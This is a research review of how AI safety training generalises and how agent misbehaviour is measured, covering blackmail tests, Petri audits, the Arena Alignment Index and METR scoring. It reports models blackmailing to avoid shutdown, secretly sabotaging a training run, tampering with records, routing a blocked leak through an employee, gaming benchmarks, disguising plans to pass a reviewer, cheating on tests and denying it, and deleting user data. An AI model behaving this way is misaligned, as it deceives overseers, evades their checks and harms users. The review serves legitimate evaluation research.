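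Some behaviour will remain too rare or too hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often use rules where they can't use rewards. Similarly, a lab that can't tell how often its assistant deletes the wrong files can require it to get the user's approval before each deletion. This makes the assistant slower and less useful to people who want it to work alone.

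## Does training against safety tests change behaviour outside them?

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a safety test usually improves its performance on that test. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on how this training affects the rest of its behaviour. In some experiments, models behaved well in the situations they had practised and badly elsewhere, while in others a small amount of training changed seemingly unrelated behaviour. Much of the difference seems to come from the content of the training data.

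### Safety training that stopped at chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code. The team then gave it ordinary safety training with chatbot-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to work by itself, so an evaluator who ran only chat tests would have missed the remaining problem.

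The team set out to produce a misbehaving model, so the experiment shows that safety training can leave such a gap but doesn't show how often this happens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in models Anthropic had released. In 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

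Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training had not covered situations of this kind. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They also considered whether the safety training, or training for other skills, had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. But further reinforcement learning made the misbehaviour rarer in their experiments, which counts against both of these explanations.

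They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

### Practising for the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in the tests. They used three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after training on different data, averaged over the three tests.

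| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about why | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the rate fell by only a third, even though every one of about 10,000 training examples showed the model turning down an opportunity very like those in the tests. To get better examples, the team added instructions that made the model think about its values while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate much more, although the model made the same choices in them.

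The team also ran a broader audit, in which an AI system looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, although an outside evaluator who ran only the three original tests would have seen a large improvement. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

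Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models differ in many other ways.

The near-zero rate may be partly due to the model recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Apollo Research and OpenAI faced the same problem when they trained models not to scheme.

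### New failures a year later

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original blackmail test, according to an Anthropic statement that The Next Web (2026) reported in May. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that the test did not cover. They wrote simulated jobs and ran them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI plays the people and events around the model under test. They kept reworking the scenarios until they found serious misbehaviour.

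In one scenario, the model works at an AI lab and has objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros, so that the training run changed nothing, and then reported success. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote a spreadsheet to remove the payment, but in other runs it refused to help or warned investors without telling the founder. In the third, a lab is about to publish a misleading safety result.

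Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. The table shows how many runs included each kind of misbehaviour, for the twelve models they tested in all three scenarios.

| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Openly changed it without permission | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
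| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The table isn't a reliable ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed the lab scenario mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might have failed just as often in a version developed against them. The sample is also so small that, by the team's method for calculating margins of error, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs of the lab scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour there harder to interpret.

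A perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other agent work. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, overrode its users in 13 of 20 runs of the lab scenario. The study did not compare models with and without the training that stopped the blackmail, so it can't show whether that training reduced other misbehaviour. The Claude models tampered with the company records less often than most of the other models, which hints that some good behaviour carried over. But Anthropic may have trained its models directly on similar cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is not an Anthropic model, never tampered with the records.

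This study's table leaves out cases in which a model coached someone else to leak information, because Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count them. In one run of the third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email confidential evidence to outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. The model then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, told her which outside channels were open and drafted the message that she posted. Opus 4.5 has a zero in the leak column, which includes only cases in which the model itself leaked information.

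The fourth failure the team describes affects the tests, because evaluators often use AI judges. Lynch and colleagues showed judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that transcripts marked "non-compliant" would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said the opposite, it gave the wrong answer in 3%. Stricter instructions reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%.

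Judges from other companies made this mistake in only 1% to 14% of attempts under the first prompt. The transcripts were about mass surveillance and the distress of AI systems, and Claude models often take a moral stand on these subjects, so other judges might be just as unreliable on subjects that matter more to them. If a lab trains a model against labels from a judge that makes this mistake, both the training and the score that seems to confirm it may be wrong.

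### Finished tasks and leaked data

Agents can also mishandle information in routine work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models twelve ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. Nobody tried to trick the models into revealing secrets, though some simulated customers were pushy. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model.

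Agents did everything correctly and handled all the data safely in 15.0% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test system. They met 74% to 94% of the individual requirements for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety. Averages can be this high even when many runs are flawed. For example, an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time will meet all ten in only 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰).

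In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's system, two models met every requirement for correctness in every run, but neither had a fully safe run. A lab that measured only task completion would have given both full marks. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, revealed it, and then recorded that it had not.

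Baek and colleagues found that the same model can score differently on the same tasks when the test system changes. On Singapore's six tasks, the model they call Model B had a perfect run 58.3% of the time in Singapore's system and 35.0% of the time in South Korea's. An evaluator who changes the test system between measurements taken before and after training could therefore mistake the effect of that change for an effect of training. Baek and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show how training on one requirement would affect another.

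### Narrow training with wide effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

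When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent deception and applied it elsewhere.

This experiment shows that narrow training can have wide effects, but it doesn't show that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad. The best evidence here for the spread of good behaviour is Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with advice, which trained a model on examples where the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only talks it through. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake in these examples, yet training on them reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests as much as training on test-like scenarios did with 28 times the data. This training also gave the best overall result in the broader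 audit, where training on test-like scenarios had failed.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, little better than with no training, so an unusual subject alone was not enough to make the training generalise.

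In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems instead of on conversations. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the team doesn't know whether such details matter or whether any stories about kind AI systems would work.

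A simpler change was to add tool descriptions to ordinary chat training and vary the instructions given at the start. The model never needed the tools, but it improved slightly faster on the agent tests. Some of the gap between chat and agent work may therefore come from superficial differences that a lab can easily cover in training.

All this evidence comes from the company that wrote the training data, built the models and ran the audits. The team also tried many datasets and could see how each affected scores on the agent tests, so the chosen dataset's scores on them may be slightly inflated. Its result in the broader audit is more convincing. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating, which is what started the problems in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

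### Why good scores go together

If good behaviour has a common source, models that do well in one category of behaviour should also do well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested this on 24 models from nine companies, using 904 scenarios that covered 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, privacy, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios.

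Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They first rescaled the 37 behaviours so that each had a variance of 1, for a total of 37. The best combination had a variance of 22.28, and its share of the total was:

$$\frac{22.28}{37} \approx 60.2\%$$

The next-best combination accounted for only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. Petrova and Burden call the main pattern a general alignment factor and compare it to general intelligence in people, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

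Self-preservation was the only behaviour that wasn't clearly linked to the general factor, at −0.113. If this is read as a correlation, the two share about 1.3% (0.113²) of their variance. With only 24 models, the true value could easily be zero. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may conflict with the rest of good behaviour, but they are inconsistent about the direction of the conflict. The figure fits better with no relationship, which would still mean that a model's general score is little help in predicting how it reacts to being shut down.

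A general factor doesn't show that training on one behaviour improves another. Suppose half the labs train their models on both honesty and privacy, and the other half train on neither. Honest models would then be better at protecting privacy, even if honesty training had no effect on privacy. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their result could arise this way.

More capable models also tended to score higher. Among the 19 models with a known score on a general capability index, the correlation between that score and the alignment factor was 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the variation in the factor (0.72² ≈ 0.52). A more capable model may simply be better at working out what a scenario calls for. Models from the same company also often share data and methods, so 24 models provide fewer than 24 independent observations.

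Petrova and Burden propose that evaluators might save money by testing a few well-chosen behaviours as a guide to the rest. This could work while labs train on all the behaviours to a similar degree. If labs concentrated on the tested ones, the short test could become a poor guide to the others, through the causal form of Goodhart's law.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

A direct test of transfer must change a model and check what else changes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as researchers to change models many times. For each of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models with two to seven billion parameters, and checked the scores before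 trying again.

The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five public benchmarks for the same failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the method had closed 75% of the gap. The team combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If a method leaves the score on any benchmark unchanged, the combined score is zero.

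The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, in conversations of up to five turns, and the methods worked in almost all of them.

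But these checks tested for the same failure in new forms. The hidden benchmark for deception, for example, could not show whether a model that had become more honest had also become more careful with private data. Outside the target failure, the team tested only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at any of them.

When the agents optimised against only one benchmark for a given failure, the improvement did not carry over. Using several benchmarks with different formats and sources makes it harder for a model to succeed by learning the quirks of one test.

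In a second experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten failures together. Chen and colleagues did not expect improvements to spread automatically. They warned that fixing one failure can worsen another, and rejected any method that did so significantly. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, had closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Since the training targeted all ten failures, this result doesn't show whether it affected any others.

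Chen and colleagues found that the agents tried to game the scores, as human developers might, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, it made training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the system that reviewed plans. The team excluded these attempts. Only one of them, a resubmission that scored higher by luck, had reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

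*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that if agents keep only the work that passes review, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the kind reviewers overlook. It also warns that people may combine many correct results into an overconfident judgement about safety. Chen and colleagues accept part of this argument and limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

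### The missing comparison

Good behaviour seems to spread more when training situations are varied, when answers explain why an action is right, and when the training somewhat resembles the work the model will later do. Variety has the broadest support, since both Kutasov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that it helped. The evidence for explanations comes mostly from Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic was involved in both studies, so other labs, with different models and training methods, might get different results. The gradient argument suggests that no kind of data will help in every case.

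None of these studies compared failures the developer trained on with failures an outside evaluator had withheld, which is the comparison that matters most to a third-party evaluator. Kutasov and colleagues came closest with their broader audit, but the developer designed both the training and the audit. In a stronger experiment, an outside evaluator would choose a wide range of failures and divide them at random into two groups. The developer would see only the first group and train the model on it. The evaluator would then test the model on both groups, using the same test system as before.

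The experiment would also need a second copy of the model, which the developer trains for equally long on unrelated data. Otherwise, the evaluator might credit the safety training with changes that any further training would have caused. The amount of transfer could then be expressed as:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{extra fall in withheld failures}}{\text{extra fall in measured failures}}$$

"Extra" means beyond the fall in the second copy. Suppose the measured and withheld failure rates both start at 10%. In the model with safety training, the measured rate falls to 2% and the withheld rate to 7%. In the second copy, the measured rate stays at 10% and the withheld rate falls to 9%. The extra fall is 8 percentage points for measured failures and 2 for withheld ones, so the transfer is 2/8, or 25%. An evaluator who ignored the second copy would calculate it as 3/8, or about 38%.

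The division into groups needs care. If false claims about running tests are in one group and false claims about reading files are in the other, some transfer between them is almost certain, but it would be weak evidence of transfer to deleting files or leaking data. The evaluator could repeat the experiment with different divisions and report the results for close and distant categories separately. To distinguish a 7% failure rate on the withheld group from a 9% rate with reasonable confidence, it would need about 2,900 runs of each copy, far more than the 20 runs per scenario in Lynch and colleagues' study.

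## What does the Arena Alignment Index show?

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how rarely they misbehave while doing real people's work. It covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Labs had not yet been able to train against this public score, so the launch results are probably less distorted by optimisation than later ones will be.

Arena counts three kinds of failure, which it calls signals. An unauthorised action is something an agent does that the user didn't allow, such as deleting files. False attribution, as UA.News describes it, means crediting a fact or statement to a source it didn't come from. Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished work or run checks when the agent hasn't. In June, Arena had used the word "bluffing" for a form of this, where an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete.

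"Alignment" usually covers much more than these three signals, including whether a model accepts human control and refuses to help with serious crimes. In its changelog, Arena calls the index a measure of "agent reliability", which fits the signals better.

### The launch results

In Arena's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87.9, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.2 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 82.7. The lowest failure rates by any model on the three signals were 0.89%, 1.98% and 2.34% of sessions. At those rates, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would see about 9, 20 and 23 failures a day, respectively. Agents took an unauthorised action in about one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages. Arena also found that newer generations of models did better than older ones.

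Opus 5.5 has the second-highest of these scores, behind OpenAI's best model, but UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, placed it sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The two accounts agree if the announcement listed only each lab's best model, because several OpenAI models scored higher than Opus 5.5. If no other lab's model did, all five models ahead of it were OpenAI's.

The scores are hard to interpret because Arena's launch summary gave no formula for them. A model with the lowest failure rate on every signal would fail in at most 5.2% of sessions (0.89 + 1.98 + 2.34), so at least 94.8% would be free of these failures. GPT-6.1 Sol's 87.9 could be a percentage of clean sessions only if it did much worse than the best model on at least one signal. The failure rates are therefore a better guide than the scores to what a user can expect.

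### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Arena lists the index with its other agent leaderboards, known together as Agent Arena. They use sessions from Agent Mode, where a user describes a job and an agent does it with tools such as web search and a command line. When Arena launched Agent Arena in June, it explained that the site picks a model at random for each session and measures how the session goes, rather than asking users to compare two answers. Arena calls this method causal tracing.

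For one signal, with outcome Y and K models, the estimated effect of model j is:

$$\text{effect}_j = E[Y \mid \text{model } j] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} E[Y \mid \text{model } i]$$

The first term is the average outcome with model j, and the second is the average across all models, each counted equally. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the overall average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena calculates each signal separately and then averages them. On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5 at its High setting, a "net improvement" of 12.19%.

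These effects depend on which other models are on the site. If a fourth model that succeeds in 20% of tasks joined the three above, the overall average would drop to 50%, and the best model's effect would double to +20 points even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Random assignment gives models available at the same time similar users and similar opening requests on average. If developers chose their own model, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest one, which would then have more chances to fail. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the study warns against comparing models.

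Session lengths can still differ after the draw. An agent with a 0.67% chance of taking an unauthorised action with each message will take at least one in about 12.5% of 20-message sessions but in only 3.3% of five-message sessions. A model that users give up on quickly may therefore look safer than one they keep working with. Comparing only long sessions doesn't solve this, because the model affects which sessions become long.

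Arena also adds models at different times. According to its changelog, it added Grok 4.7 to the agent leaderboard on 24 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 27 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 2 October, six days before it launched the index. If users' tasks changed over the summer, older models will have faced a different mix of tasks from newer ones. Arena's agent method gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the problem.

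Random assignment also doesn't make the results apply elsewhere. They describe how a model behaves with Arena's users and harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes showed how much a model's results can change when the system around it changes.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A simple program can detect when an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. Unauthorised actions are much harder to detect, because someone has to work out what the user allowed. For example, "Tidy up this folder" may or may not include permission to delete old drafts. Someone has to compare what the agent claimed with what it did to identify deceptive completion.

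Reviewing 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take people 15,000 hours, so an AI judge probably does most of this work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* validated such a judge and used it to find "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than the record shows. On 12 October, Arena switched to an AI judge for a related signal, errors in command-line work. Its fixed rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors.

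Even an accurate judge can distort rates this low. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags, then:

$$\text{flagged} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sessions. It would flag 0.95% of sessions from a model that fails in 0.5% of them, and 1.40% from a model that fails in 1%. The first model fails half as often, but its flagged rate would be only about a third lower, and more than half of its flagged sessions would be false alarms. To correct for this, an evaluator needs people to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions.

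The judge may also make more mistakes with some models than with others. It has more claims to check when an agent describes every step than when an agent just hands over a file. Arena itself found that AI judges favour their own answers, which is another reason to check the labels separately for each lab's models.

### Changing definitions and the November update

Two recent changes to Agent Arena show how much a metric's definition can affect scores. Until 30 September, its steerability signal measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that needed ten corrections and acted on nine would have scored 90%, while one that needed two and acted on one would have scored 50%, despite making far fewer mistakes. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time.

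The command-line signal had a similar fault. It measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so a model that made no errors got no credit. The version introduced on 12 October counts failures per command instead, and many models' positions changed. Neither change was made to the Alignment Index, but its results depend on similar choices, such as whether to count failures per session, per message or per action.

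On 18 November, Arena updated its signals and definitions again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models by scores in the hundreds and thousands instead of percentages of net improvement. It also showed results for task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and command-line reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,329, all at their Max settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, the leader when the Alignment Index launched, was thirteenth. Alignment had its own leaderboard by then, so these coding scores don't update the alignment ranking of 8 October.

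### How precise is a rate of 0.89%?

Ninety thousand sessions divided among 27 models gives about 3,300 each. If a model failed in 0.89% of 3,300 sessions, the 95% confidence interval would be:

$$0.0089 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0089 \times 0.9911}{3{,}300}} \approx 0.0089 \pm 0.0032$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly range from about 0.6% to 1.2%. A model that joined shortly before the launch may have had fewer sessions, and nine failures in 1,000 sessions would give a wider interval, from roughly 0.5% to 1.7%.

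The figure of 0.89% is also the lowest of 27, so chance has probably made it lower than the model's true rate, just as chance inflates the score of the best of 27 variants in private testing. Even if all 27 models had a true rate of 1.2%, the lowest observed rate would be about 0.8% on average.

These calculations leave out labelling errors and assume that the sessions are independent. If one person brings several similar jobs to the same model, those sessions provide less information than sessions from different people would. This matters less on Arena than on a site where people stay with one model, because Arena draws the model separately for each session.

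The sessions also differ in how much an agent could do wrong. In one week before the June launch, Arena counted 128,244 sessions, of which 75.6% used at least one tool and 41.1% ran commands. An agent that uses no tools has little opportunity to do harm such as deleting a file. If the index had the same mix and agents took unauthorised actions in 1% of all sessions, the rate would be about 1.3% among sessions with tools. If every such action involved the command line, the rate would be 2.4% among sessions that ran commands. A developer who gives an agent access to a command line should therefore expect unauthorised actions more often than the overall rate.

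### What the three signals leave out

Petrova and Burden sort their 37 behaviours into honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming. Arena's signals cover part of honesty and one aspect of respecting a user's limits. They don't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page or avoids manipulating the person it works for.

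They would also miss much of the harm an agent does to other people on its user's behalf. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which each model had $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as possible. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Two weeks later, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models on Arena's index. The simulation doesn't show how often the models would cheat real suppliers, but an agent can be honest with its user while deceiving other people.

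A simple failure rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. An agent that wipes a company's database and one that deletes a scratch file would each count as one failed session. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes developers' reports that the model had deleted critical files and whole databases without permission. The entry includes an AI-generated summary and is little help in estimating how common such losses are.

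The label "deceptive" also suggests intent, which is hard to establish from a transcript. An agent may falsely say it ran the tests because it lost track of what it had done, or because it wanted to look successful. Anthropic distinguishes a model that makes an ordinary mistake from one that understands it is acting against its operator, because the two need different safeguards. Both would mislead the user, so it is reasonable for Arena to count both, but a lab can't tell from the rate alone which problem to fix.

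### What a lab could improve

Preqin, which compiles data on private companies, lists the Alignment Index among Arena's services. If the feedback samples that Arena sells to labs included sessions with failures on the three signals, a lab could see which situations lowered its score and train on similar ones.

Some of the resulting gains would be real. A model that learned to ask before deleting files would save users' work. But a lab could also raise its score by training its model to say less. Suppose an agent claims to have checked its work in 40% of sessions and a tenth of those claims are false, so it makes a false claim in 4% of sessions. If training reduces the claims to 20% of sessions and a tenth are still false, the failure rate halves to 2%, even though the agent's claims are no more reliable and it may not be checking its work any more often.

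A model could also reduce false attribution by naming fewer sources. It could make unauthorised actions rare by asking permission before every step, though many users would find that tiresome. Arena's other agent leaderboards help counter these tactics because they reward finished work and satisfied users. In the week of 5–11 October, Claude Opus 5.5 at its Max setting ranked first on Arena's general agent leaderboard. A buyer who compared that ranking with the Alignment Index would see that the top agent for getting work done was not the top one for avoiding these failures.

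None of these changes would necessarily make a model more honest with suppliers or better at resisting malicious instructions. Earlier experiments on safety training showed that this depends on what the model learns from the training data and how widely it applies what it learns.

### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Days later, the related model GPT-6.1 Sol led a public index in which one of the three signals is unauthorised actions.

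The two results are compatible because Sol and Astra are different models, despite sharing a version number, and were tested differently. OpenAI could look for dangerous behaviour before release, while Arena measured what happened when members of the public gave agents ordinary work. Sol's score is therefore poor evidence about Astra, and not much better evidence about how Sol would have done in OpenAI's tests.

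A public ranking can also make a lab look safer than it is, because it leaves out models the lab decides not to release. By 22 November, Arena listed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, sixth for coding, but that rank is not evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem it found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Real sessions or staged tests

Arena's main argument for using real sessions is that people give agents more varied and complex work than test designers can keep up with. In one week, users set 160,480 tasks in Agent Mode. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8%. The longest jobs included an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a live schedule of televised sport. Failures in such sessions happened to real users, and their measured frequency is about what Arena's users experience.

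A model also has less reason to suspect a test when a real person is asking for real work. Anthropic chose its main cases of agent misbehaviour from simulations in which the model had not mentioned being tested. It warned that this could not rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness, and that a simulated workplace is never a perfect copy of a real one.

But all Arena sessions take place on the same site. If Arena's tools and instructions are distinctive, a model trained on enough of its sessions could learn to recognise them and behave better there than elsewhere. Arena could check for this by occasionally changing the tool names and instructions and seeing whether failure rates rise.

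Ordinary users also seldom create the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as the one in Lynch and colleagues' simulated AI lab, where a model had objected to an experiment and could secretly change it. Ninety thousand sessions of coding, research and planning might include no comparable conflict, and if one occurred, Arena would see only one model's response.

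## What can an evaluator conclude from a test result?

An evaluator who has tested a model can make claims of very different strength about it. The weakest is that a particular version of the model got a particular score on a particular test. Stronger claims are, in increasing order, that the model's failure rate in similar conditions is below some limit, that it lacks a dangerous capability, and that it is safe to deploy. Evaluators can usually support a claim about a score, but nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe to deploy.

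### A score on one test

To claim that a model scored X, an evaluator has to record which version it tested, with what tools, instructions and budget, and how it marked the results. Evaluators can do all of this now, but marking has become surprisingly hard, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

METR expresses an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

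| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities.

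METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it doesn't follow from METR's own test.

Other evaluators have the same trouble. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five advanced models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most of them denied it when asked. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, had some errors that could inflate scores and others that lowered them. On one benchmark, agents could read the right answers in a file the researchers had left accessible, or look them up on websites that host copies. The same agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing.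 The Princeton team found these faults by auditing its own test system, and readers could not have identified them from the scores alone. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* similarly notes that some errors in tests for deception are found only when a person reads the transcripts.

A single run per task also hides how erratic an agent is. If an agent succeeds in a share p of repeated attempts at the same task, the Princeton team scores its consistency as:

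$$\text{consistency} = (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency. One that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly.

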